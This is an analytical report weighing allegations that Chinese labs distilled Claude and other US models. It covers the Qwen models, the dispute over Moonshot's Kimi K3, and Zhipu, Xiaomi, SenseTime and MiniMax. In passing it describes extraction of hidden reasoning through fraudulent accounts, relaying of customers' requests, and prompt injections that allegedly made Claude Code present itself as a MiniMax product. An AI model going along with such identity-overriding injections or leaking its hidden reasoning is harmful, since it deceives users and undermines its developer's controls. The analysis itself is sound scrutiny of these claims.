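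Anthropic says the campaign distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The claim about Qwen 3.5 is hard to reconcile with the dates of the traffic Anthropic counted. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 model in mid-February 2026, within two weeks of Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 and more than two months before the period covered by the letter. That model cannot have learned from any of the 151 million exchanges. Anthropic may mean later Qwen 3.5 models, or it may have seen earlier traffic that it left out of both counts. It does not estimate how much any of the Qwen models improved.

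### Claude in Alibaba's own research

Anthropic says that Claude also helped Alibaba develop its internal infrastructure for building models, create reinforcement-learning environments and advance research on model architecture. Alibaba would be using Claude for this work much as an American lab uses its own coding agents, rather than distilling it. Anthropic devotes only three sentences to this use, although it could matter more than distillation in the long run.

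The infrastructure for model development is the software that runs experiments and training. It divides a model and its data among thousands of processors, saves progress, and restarts the run when a machine fails. Training a coding agent with reinforcement learning also requires running thousands of attempts at once, each in its own isolated computer environment, and processors can sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. If better scheduling raised the share of time processors spent on useful work from 40% to 50%, Alibaba would get a quarter more training from the same chips.

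A reinforcement-learning environment for programming can start with a bug already fixed in a real project. An engineer goes back to the version before the fix, gets it to install and run, and writes a description of the problem. The engineer then selects tests that fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one, and hides them from the model. During training, the model reads the description, edits the code and earns a reward if the hidden tests pass.

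Much of this work is tedious, and a lab needs many environments. If each took half a day, 10,000 of them would take one engineer about 20 working years. A coding agent can do much of the job even if it can't fix the bug itself, because the project's history already contains the fix. A Qwen model trained in the resulting environment can therefore learn to fix bugs that Claude cannot.

Environments do wear out, however. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model learns from a group of 16 attempts only if some score better than others. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, and every attempt either succeeds or fails, the chance of a useful group is

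$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}.$$

This is almost 1 when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to about 15% when the model succeeds 99% of the time, since most groups then contain no failures. A lab has to keep making harder environments as its model improves, and losing Claude would slow that work. The environments also need accurate tests. If Claude wrote a test that accepted a wrong solution, training would reward that solution, and Alibaba would need engineers or another model to catch the mistake.

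Research on model architecture concerns the design of the network. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A researcher with an idea for a method that needs less computation has to write an efficient version of it, train small models with the old and new designs under the same conditions, and repeat the comparison at several sizes, because an advantage in a small model can disappear in a large one. Claude could write the code, set up the runs and analyse the results, but Alibaba would still have to supply the chips. A design that reached the same quality with 20% less computation would have the same effect as adding 25% more chips to every later training run.

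Anthropic does not name any environment, design or infrastructure that came out of this work. "Help" could mean that Claude proposed and tested a new architecture, or that it fixed the labels on a researcher's graphs. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of exchanges, and a few thousand well-chosen sessions could be more useful than millions of transcripts. Alibaba has its own coding models, so it gained from Claude only to the extent that Claude helped more than they would have. That gain may have been small in routine programming, but it was probably larger in kernels and long research tasks, which Anthropic says Alibaba was also trying to distil.

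### What 860 exchanges a day can show

On the busiest day, a little under 3 million exchanges came from a little over 3,500 accounts, or slightly under 860 per account. At that rate, an account in use around the clock would send a request about every 100 seconds, and one in use for eight hours would send one about every 34 seconds.

People do not type prompts at that pace all day, so software almost certainly sent most of the requests, but that software could have been a coding agent. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, it sends the model a request, receives a command to open a file, runs the command and sends the result back in another request. It does the same for each search, edit and test. If a typical task takes 60 requests, an account reaches 860 after about 14 tasks. One engineer running several agents at once could do that, and an account from a reseller may serve several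 engineers.

Ordinary work could also account for the total on the busiest day. If each engineer's agents sent 500 requests a day, 6,000 engineers would generate 3 million. That would be a large share of Alibaba's programmers, but not an absurd one. Some of its engineers presumably did use Claude for everyday work, since Alibaba has banned them from using Claude Code, and its affiliate Ant had given staff corporate Claude accounts. Anthropic describes the operators as "affiliated with Alibaba", which could include many people outside the Qwen lab.

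Averages over a longer period, by contrast, can understate how intensively accounts were used. The 25,000 accounts in the letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day. A person using a chatbot could produce that average, but it could also come from intense automated use of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic soon banned or Alibaba soon abandoned. At the peak rate of 860 exchanges a day, an account would reach 1,150 in about 32 hours.

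The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of the amount of training data. An agent normally sends the whole session so far with each new request, so the last request in a task repeats most of the earlier ones. A lab might turn the whole task into a single training example. At 200 requests per task, 151 million exchanges would contain about 755,000 tasks, slightly fewer than the 800,000 examples in R1's fine-tuning set, though each would usually be much longer. Alibaba would then discard failed tasks and perhaps many duplicates. If the exchanges were mostly single questions with single answers, they could yield more than 100 million examples before filtering.

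Some of the requests may not have produced training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean material it had already extracted, and a lab may also send requests to grade answers or to find a prompt that works. In Alibaba's case, Anthropic describes the 151 million as the scale of "distillation attacks", but does not say whether this excludes the research and engineering work. Some accounts in the two pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which complicates the count further.

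Anthropic could clear up much of this without publishing anybody's code. It could give the share of the 151 million exchanges that contained the fixed prompt, the most direct sign of distillation it describes. It could also show how the traffic varied by hour and day. Engineers' requests should drop overnight in China and during public holidays, while a program collecting training data can run at any time. Many near-identical tasks across unrelated accounts would also suggest data collection, because engineers in different teams seldom have the same bug to fix.

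The fixed prompt, if Anthropic describes it accurately, makes it likely that Alibaba was distilling Claude on some scale. The traffic figures show that somebody was using Claude very heavily through these accounts, but not how much of that use was distillation.

### The replies

Freifeld notes that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter. It also had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the paper published its article the next day. Reuters' September story about the larger count, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, does not include a reply from Alibaba either. Alibaba may have had legal reasons to be careful in June, because the Pentagon had just added it to a list of companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, and Alibaba was challenging the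 decision.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the Global Times article, instead relies on Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder", meaning that Anthropic wanted to deny others the methods the industry had used to advance. He said that distillation was a common way to compress models and that Chinese companies had progressed through lawful data and better algorithms. He also accused Anthropic of trying to distract from its own misuse of data, and the article cites Anthropic's settlement with authors in support.

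Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and a prompt designed to extract reasoning, neither of which Tian addresses in the article. His assurance about lawful data is as hard for outsiders to check as Anthropic's accusation. His proposal for international rules that distinguish legitimate innovation from malicious infringement is useful. Such rules would have to specify, for example, whether a company may train on Claude transcripts bought from a reseller.

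The Chinese government has responded in more general terms. In April, before the letter, the foreign ministry called a White House accusation of industrial-scale distillation "groundless". The Ministry of Commerce later denied, in a statement about threatened American sanctions (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*), that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Those positions are consistent if the ministry meant that companies in both countries distil their own models or ones whose licences allow it. The denial would cover Alibaba, but the ministry was responding to accusations against Moonshot.

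Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report, from May 2025, describes large amounts of synthetic training data and attributes it to Alibaba's own models. Earlier Qwen models extracted text from documents and generated new mathematics and programming material, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B produced candidate solutions for the first stage of reasoning training. Alibaba then distilled the larger Qwen3 models into the smaller ones, which it says took about a tenth of the GPU time needed to put each small model through the full training process.

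That report is a year older than the traffic Anthropic counted, so it can neither support nor refute the claims about Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It shows that Alibaba already had a working system for distilling its large models into smaller ones. If Claude's transcripts improved one large Qwen model, Alibaba could pass much of that improvement to the smaller models without sending Claude more requests.

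## Moonshot: the dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and six days later a White House official accused the company of distilling Claude to build it. K3 scored close to the best American models of that month, and Moonshot published the model's parameters and much of its design. Outsiders can therefore see part of what the company built itself, which helps them judge how much distillation can contribute to a strong model.

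Moonshot is based in Beijing. According to Fortune (2026), it raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of more than $20 billion, and its investors include Alibaba.

### Size, design and scores

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, released in July 2025, had 1 trillion and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). K3 can take in a million tokens at once and read images. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes several changes to the design. The model divides most of its parameters among 896 blocks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them, fewer than 2%, for each token. This lets the model be very large without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer. A method called Attention Residuals lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers, whereas an ordinary model adds them up.

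The third change, Kimi Delta Attention, handles long inputs by keeping a running memory of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper independent of K3's development, examined the configuration that Moonshot released and found this memory in 69 of the 93 layers. The other 24 still make the full comparison. The pattern matches that of Kimi-Linear-48B, an earlier Moonshot model, at 58 times the scale, so Moonshot had tried this part of the design on its own model before K3.

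Moonshot says K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If that refers to the computation needed to reach a given quality, K3 needs about 40% as much as K2's recipe would. Moonshot attributes the gain to both the new design and "refined training and data recipes", and doesn't say how much each contributed. If the training data included answers from Claude, any gain from them would be counted under the data recipes.

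The table gives some of the scores from the launch post. All are percentages except GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings, as in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
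| SWE Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| PostTrain Bench (training another model) | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's 92-point lead on GDPval-AA means judges would prefer its work to K3's about 63% of the time. The comparison may slightly understate Fable 5's lead, because Opus 4.8 answered some requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked.

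Companies often choose tests that suit them, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports suspicions that Moonshot had trained K3 to do well on standard benchmarks. Outside results still put K3 near the top. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the GDPval-AA scores, ranked K3 second to Fable 5 on its test of office work by agents, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind comparisons of website code.

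### Kratsios, Anthropic and OpenAI

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made the first accusation about K3 on 22 July. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", he wrote on X, in a post Chiacu quoted for Reuters. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The quoted passages do not describe the information behind the distillation claim or give the number of exchanges or accounts involved.

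In February, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. In September, it attributed over 23 million more for May to July, an average of 250,000 a day. It also said Moonshot had secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way, most of them to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and built a system to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from them for training.

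The relayed requests averaged about 56 per account, or fewer than six a day. A hobbyist could easily send more, so a supplier looking at one account at a time would probably have noticed nothing unusual. The requests also contained material that customers had entrusted to Moonshot. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to have ties to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of one person's movements using footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another, an engineer at a large state-owned enterprise, exposed working passwords from several Chinese companies.

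Moonshot might have relayed requests partly to save money or computing power. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and Opus 4.8 costs $25 at list price, so relaying a K3 customer's requests to Opus would normally lose money. But resellers usually charge about 14% of list price, which would cut the cost of the Opus tokens to $3.50 and leave a comfortable margin. Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi model these customers had chosen. A shortage of chips would explain the relaying, but not why Moonshot built a system to extract reasoning from the saved answers.

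OpenAI made the third accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to obtain the reasoning that its models normally hide. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it shut the operation down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related.

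OpenAI's 16,000 prompts are far fewer than Anthropic's 23 million exchanges, but OpenAI counted only prompts that matched a specific way of extracting reasoning, while Anthropic counted every exchange it linked to Moonshot. A few thousand good reasoning traces can be useful, as the s1 experiment showed with 1,000. But OpenAI does not say how many attempts succeeded or how many of the prompts came from the core cluster, so Moonshot's people may have sent far fewer than 16,000.

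Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot. The company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That is a fair reason not to describe the technique, but OpenAI could have said what kind of evidence it had, as Anthropic did when it named Moonshot in February. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so others could find it too, and the technique alone can't identify Moonshot.

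### How much training fits into fifteen days

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered Kratsios sarcastically. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as writing that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". However, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that Fable 5 first came out three weeks before 1 July.

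| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it for all users after a US export-control order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns; OpenAI sees the first signs of the campaign against its own models |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
| 24–25 July | OpenAI counts 16,000 extraction prompts |
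| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for releasing K3's parameters |
| 28 July | OpenAI shuts the campaign down |

Moonshot could therefore have queried Fable 5 for about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and 15 in July. Resellers couldn't have provided access between those periods, because Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone, but Moonshot could have kept using any answers it had saved.

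Xian is right that nobody could pre-train K3 in that time. DeepSeek needed nearly two months to pre-train V3, which has less than a quarter of K3's parameters. Moonshot must have settled K3's size and architecture and done most or all of its pre-training before Fable 5 existed. But a lab can add a teacher model's answers near the end of training, and fine-tuning on them is quick.

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly Moonshot could have fine-tuned K3. DeepSeek processed about 270 billion tokens a day when it pre-trained V3. At that speed, the same machines would have processed R1's whole fine-tuning set, about 4.3 billion tokens, in less than half an hour. Fine-tuning is less efficient than pre-training and K3 is a bigger model, but even if the job took a hundred times as long, Moonshot could have finished in under two days. Moonshot could also have collected the data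 quickly. At the pace Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in July, it would have gathered about 2.6 million exchanges in three days.

The order of K3's later training is a stronger objection to Kratsios's claim. Unofficial notes on Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3*, describe three stages. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, which differed in subject and reasoning effort. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate the specialists on that model's own attempts. This last stage is also distillation, but from models that all belonged to Moonshot.

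Fable's answers would normally have gone into the first stage. If Moonshot collected them in July, it then had about two weeks to train nine specialists, combine them and test the result, and the launch post describes test runs of 24 and 48 hours. That schedule looks nearly impossible for a model of this size, although Moonshot could have added a short final round of fine-tuning or used Fable to grade answers. Collecting the answers from 9 to 12 June would have left about five weeks, which is tight but more plausible. Xian's reply leaves out those three days, the most important ones in the timeline.

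The burst of 16,000 prompts that OpenAI described came more than a week after K3's launch, so it can't have contributed to the scores that impressed people on 16 July. Only the earlier, low-level activity could have. If OpenAI has identified the right company, most of the campaign was for a later model.

### Fable or Opus?

Kratsios named Fable, and in September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but they gave no figures. Anthropic's report of the same month does not support the claim. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by another lab. It also says that the campaigns it attributes to specific Chinese labs targeted Opus-class models.

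Anthropic had a strong reason to publicise the theft of its best model, so its silence counts against the claim but doesn't disprove it. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers in ways that Anthropic couldn't trace to it, such as buying logs from a reseller. The government may also have had its own intelligence. Anthropic says only that the "vast majority" of the 300,000 relayed requests went to Opus, so thousands could still have gone to other models.

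Benchmarking is also a possible innocent explanation for some of the Fable traffic. Moonshot's launch post gives Fable 5's scores on more than 30 tests. Moonshot copied some scores from other organisations and credits a third party with at least one set of Fable runs, but someone had to run the remaining tests on Fable. Anthropic's rules barred Moonshot from doing so itself. An agency that saw Moonshot's name attached to a batch of Fable answers could have mistaken benchmarking for distillation, particularly if it couldn't read the prompts.

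The agencies' list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled has 18 entries, and several are odd. One is GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have downloaded and trained on without opening an account or evading any block, so it doesn't belong in a warning about unauthorised extraction. Another is GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would have been a poor source of training data for a model built in 2025. The list also includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", which is a nickname for the same Google image generator.

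As with DeepSeek, the agencies may simply have listed every American model they saw the company use. Apart from Fable 5, every model on the list dates from 2025 or earlier. The list leaves out the 2026 Opus models, although Anthropic says it was seeing heavy Moonshot traffic to Opus-class models that spring and summer. The agencies may have taken an older list and added Fable 5 because of the information Kratsios had mentioned in July. If so, the advisory does not independently confirm Kratsios's post.

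The agencies' other specific claim is that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. The timing at least makes this possible, because GPT-4o had been available for more than a year when K2 came out.

The evidence that Moonshot distilled Opus is considerably better. Anthropic gives figures and a time period, and describes how Moonshot saved and processed the answers. If the 23 million exchanges were spread evenly from May to July, about 19 million took place before K3's launch, and Moonshot had far more time to train on them than on anything from Fable. However, Anthropic says only that Moonshot extracted the reasoning "to train its models", and does not say that K3 was one of them.

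### The experts' objections

Shen reports that several AI experts called Kratsios's accusation "political" and "reckless" the day after he made it. They pointed to K3's technical innovations and said he had offered no justification. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had just described Moonshot's conduct as a "heist", but the experts argued that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds a copyright in a model's output.

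The legal objection is a good answer to Helberg's language, but it doesn't show that Moonshot did nothing wrong. A company can break a supplier's terms, open accounts under false names or pay with stolen cards without infringing anyone's copyright. The objection also has no bearing on where K3's training data came from.

The experts were right about the evidence in July, when the only public evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's answers was one official's post. Anthropic's September report strengthened the case that Moonshot distilled Claude, but not the narrower claim about Fable.

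Their technical argument refutes the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Claude. Claude's answers are text, so they would not have shown Moonshot how to arrange K3's layers or balance the work among 896 experts. A model can help researchers with such problems, as Anthropic says Claude did at Alibaba, but Anthropic makes no such allegation about Moonshot. The argument doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, because a lab can invent a better architecture and also train on a rival's answers, and Moonshot's published methods don't rule that out.

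Moonshot did not answer requests for comment from CyberScoop about the White House accusation or from Scientific American for *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, and Xian's post addressed only Fable. China's Ministry of Commerce, which had already denied the accusation over K3, rejected the advisory on 9 September as lacking any factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Neither the ministry nor Xian has explained the relayed requests, which remain the most specific allegation against Moonshot.

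### Dividing the credit

The natural way to measure distillation's contribution is to train K3 with and without Claude's answers and take the difference in scores. Only Moonshot could do this, and it would be very expensive. The difference would still not be a fixed share of the model's ability, because distillation and reinforcement learning affect each other.

Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of programming tasks. It reaches 45% with distillation alone, 55% with reinforcement learning alone, and 68% with both. Distillation therefore adds 25 points to the base model, but only 13 to a model that has already had reinforcement learning. Both figures are correct. An American official would prefer the first and Moonshot the second, but the second is the relevant one for judging how much Moonshot would have lost if it had been cut off from Claude, because it would still have had its base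 model and its reinforcement learning.

K3 beat Opus 4.8, then the newest Opus model, on all eight coding tests in the launch post, which imitation alone would not explain. If Moonshot did train on Opus's answers, that may have given K3 a better starting point and saved computation, but filtering or, more likely, Moonshot's own reinforcement learning took K3 further. Moonshot also can't have faked these scores by secretly passing the test questions to Opus, because Opus scored lower. Anyone with enough hardware can check this directly by running K3's published parameters.

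Fable would have been a better teacher than Opus, since it beat K3 on five of those eight tests. How much credit Moonshot deserves for K3 therefore depends partly on which Claude model it used. Imitation could in principle account for much of K3's coding skill if Moonshot used Fable, but if it used Opus, it had to achieve the last part of the improvement itself.

K3 trailed the Claude models most on Humanity's Last Exam. Without tools, it scored six points below Opus 4.8 and ten below Fable 5. With tools, the gap to Opus shrank to two points. This pattern is at most suggestive of distillation. A model trained on Claude's answers might show it after picking up Claude's working methods but not its knowledge, since the 2023 experiments found that imitation transfers facts poorly. But K3 might also show it without having been trained on Claude's answers, because Moonshot says it concentrated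 the model's training on long, difficult tasks.

If Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s in Thailand, as Kratsios claimed, it had better hardware than export controls were supposed to allow, and computing power would explain more of K3's improvement over K2. Both allegations can be true, but the more of the improvement came from the chips, the less of it can be attributed to Claude. A ban on Claude would not have affected Moonshot's access to the chips.

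Moonshot also seems to have relied less on American models for some engineering work as K3 improved. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the project. In Moonshot's own test of that work, K3 performed competitively with Fable 5 and substantially better than Opus 4.8. If this is accurate, Moonshot had little reason by then to use Opus for kernel work, though it could still have been using Opus's reasoning for other purposes.

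American developers have used Kimi models in a similar way, though Moonshot gives its models away. Fortune reports that the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, which was released the day before K3. Crediting Moonshot with most of Inkling on that basis alone would be strange. Kimi's contribution to Inkling depends on how much of the data's effect remained in the final model and what Thinking Machines did afterwards. The same questions apply to K3 and Claude.

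On current evidence, Claude's answers probably helped with K3's post-training, and most of them probably came from Opus. Much of the improvement over K2 more likely came from a model nearly three times as large, a more efficient design and extensive reinforcement learning than from Claude's answers. This could be wrong if Moonshot used a lot of Claude's output in pre-training, which it may have started months earlier.

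Moonshot could settle the part of the dispute about Fable fairly easily. Labs save copies of a model throughout training, and Moonshot presumably has one from before 9 June. If that copy already scored close to the final K3, Fable's contribution must have been small. If the scores jumped in the following weeks, Moonshot would have to show that its own reinforcement learning caused the jump. Anthropic could help settle the part about Opus by publishing daily totals for Moonshot's traffic and the number of exchanges from which Moonshot tried to recover reasoning.

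## Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime: US models as graders, data writers and engineers

The dispute over K3 is mostly about whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. The allegations against Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax also cover other work involved in developing a model, such as cleaning training data, building training tasks, grading the model's attempts and monitoring the training run. A lab that uses Claude for this work may end up with a better model that was trained on fairly little of Claude's text.

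Anthropic accuses all four labs, but the NSA, CISA and FBI name only two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, so the claims about Xiaomi and SenseTime come only from Anthropic. The agencies also say that StepFun, a Shanghai lab missing from Anthropic's report, used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. The table shows where each alleged use fits in the process of making a model. The last row comes from the agencies and the others from Anthropic.

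| Stage | Job | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Cleaning reasoning traces, scoring and filtering examples | Zhipu |
| Training data | Tidying long conversations, writing both sides of new ones | Xiaomi |
| Practice tasks | Writing tasks with solutions and tests | Zhipu |
| Practice tasks | Rebuilding software environments from recorded sessions | Xiaomi |
| Grading | Judging answers | Zhipu, Xiaomi |
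| Training runs | Writing the distillation software, launching and monitoring runs | SenseTime |
| General engineering | Writing, analysing and refining code | MiniMax |

Anthropic doesn't say how the labs used the grades. The labs could have used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, to filter training data or to evaluate a finished model.

### Zhipu's cleaning operation

Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Zhipu in 17 days of June and July 2026, and over 3 million of them seem to fall within ten days in June. It says that in those ten days Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, recorded the traces and sent them back through Claude for cleaning.

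An extracted trace may start mid-thought, mix languages or contain remarks about the prompt that drew it out. A student model would learn those oddities along with the reasoning, so a lab has a model rewrite each trace as a self-contained example in a standard format. DeepSeek used its own V3 to do similar tidying for R1, and Zhipu could presumably have used GLM. However, Claude's interface returns a reference to the hidden reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot found a way to make Claude turn those references back into text. If Zhipu's system did this too, Zhipu could not have replaced Claude with another model.

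Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in what it calls the extraction cleaner, but also says most of the 3 million exchanges were for cleaning. Both can be true only if Zhipu cleaned a lot of material outside that system or in several passes. Either way, Zhipu got far fewer than 3 million training examples from the ten days, because most requests processed text it already had.

If each of the 770,609 exchanges produced one trace of 5,000 tokens, Zhipu would have collected about 3.9 billion tokens. That is compatible with the agencies' entry on Zhipu, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* summarises as billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 data for developing step-by-step reasoning. However, the agencies did not rule out Anthropic as the source of their figure, so the two may not be independent.

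Zhipu also allegedly had Claude write programming tasks, solutions and tests. For a small task such as merging overlapping calendar bookings, Claude would write the description, a program that solves it and a set of tests. Zhipu would run the program against the tests and discard the task if the program failed. GLM would then attempt the task many times, earning a reward whenever its own program passed. GLM wouldn't need to see Claude's solution, which is only used to check that the task is solvable and the tests work. This check can miss errors, because Claude can misread the task the same way in both the solution and the tests.

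This is very different from imitation, since GLM can find better solutions than Claude's. But Claude chose the tasks, and a lab that relies on one outside model for tasks will tend to train only on the kinds that model produces. Anthropic also alleges that Zhipu tried to obtain cyber-security skills from several American models before releasing GLM-5.3.

### Xiaomi's replayed sessions

Anthropic says Xiaomi saved full requests and responses from customers using its MiMo models, often through the coding tools OpenClaw and OpenCode, and replayed those sessions through Claude. Anthropic counted over 400,000 requests from more than 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April 2026. Xiaomi apparently used Claude's answers as training data and, unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not pass them off to customers as its own.

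A replay gives Xiaomi two answers to the same real problem. Xiaomi can fine-tune MiMo on Claude's answer or use the pair to train MiMo to prefer the better one, much as Chen and colleagues did with answers from GPT-5-Chat. Anthropic says the data was meant for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Rebuilding the software environment is harder. Suppose a customer asked MiMo why an online shop charged tax twice. The recorded session would contain the files MiMo opened, the commands it ran and the error messages, but not the rest of the shop's code. Claude would have to work out which libraries the shop used, write stand-ins for the missing files and get the program to run with the bug still in it. Once someone adds a test for the correct tax, Xiaomi can have later versions of MiMo attempt the repair as many times as it wants.

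An environment built from a public project's history is more reliable than one rebuilt from a recorded session, because the needed files and the correct fix already exist. But recorded sessions show what customers actually ask for and where MiMo failed. If rebuilding and checking one environment took 50 requests, 400,000 requests would be enough for 8,000 environments. The real number must be lower, since Xiaomi allegedly also used Claude to shorten rambling conversations, invent new ones and rate answers.

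Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned this from the start, though it writes only that Xiaomi "may" have had this intent. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro with a free trial, then extended it, and most of the replays began just as the trial was ending. The timing is suggestive, but companies also give new models away for a few weeks simply to attract users. Someone at Xiaomi could have had the idea in the last week of the trial, when there were the most saved sessions.

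### SenseTime's data and MiniMax's reseller

Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime or MiniMax, and its accounts of them are much shorter. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. Qian had found no confirmation that resellers systematically sold their logs, or any confirmation of who bought them. SenseTime is the first buyer Anthropic has named, though Anthropic hasn't published evidence of a sale.

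SenseTime then allegedly used Claude to write the software that turned such transcripts into training data, and to launch and monitor the training runs. Claude would be working as an engineer here, and none of its text would need to reach the student model. To launch a run, an agent fills in the settings, checks that the data loads and starts the job on the cluster. To monitor it, the agent reads the logs every few minutes, checks whether the loss has stopped falling or suddenly jumped, and restarts the run from the last saved copy if a machine has failed.

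The work is dull, and mistakes are expensive. If a run on 2,048 GPUs fails at midnight and the cluster sits idle for eight hours, that wastes about $33,000 at $2 per GPU hour. An hour-long Claude session can cost less than a dollar. A simple script can catch a crash but can't read an unfamiliar error message and fix the cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether SenseTime used Claude only to catch crashes or also to diagnose and fix them, so it's unclear how much Claude contributed.

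The two American accounts differ most on MiniMax. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that in late 2025 MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software work and distilled several Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model. They also say it used prompt injections (instructions slipped into the text a model reads) to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. This could have served distillation, since a lab that trains on recorded sessions would want the assistant in them to use the lab's own name. But the agencies' description also fits ordinary internal use, since many companies rename outside models for their staff.

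Their list of teacher models again conflicts with release dates, though less than the list for DeepSeek did. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro could have helped only with an update such as M2.1. The list also includes "Gemini 1", which Google had long since replaced.

Anthropic instead says in its September report that MiniMax built its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted the customers' sessions for training. That is a reasonable guess, since a model company running an ordinary reseller would surely sell its own models too. It remains a guess because reselling American models can be profitable by itself, and customers of a grey-market service want the models they can't buy openly.

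Anthropic's February figure of over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax may include requests from unrelated programmers using the reseller, if the service was already running then and Anthropic counted its traffic as MiniMax's. MiniMax would not have written those prompts, but it could still have trained on the answers.

### Jobs that a Chinese model could do instead

DeepSeek used its own earlier models for several of these tasks when it built R1, and Chinese open-weight models have improved a great deal since then.

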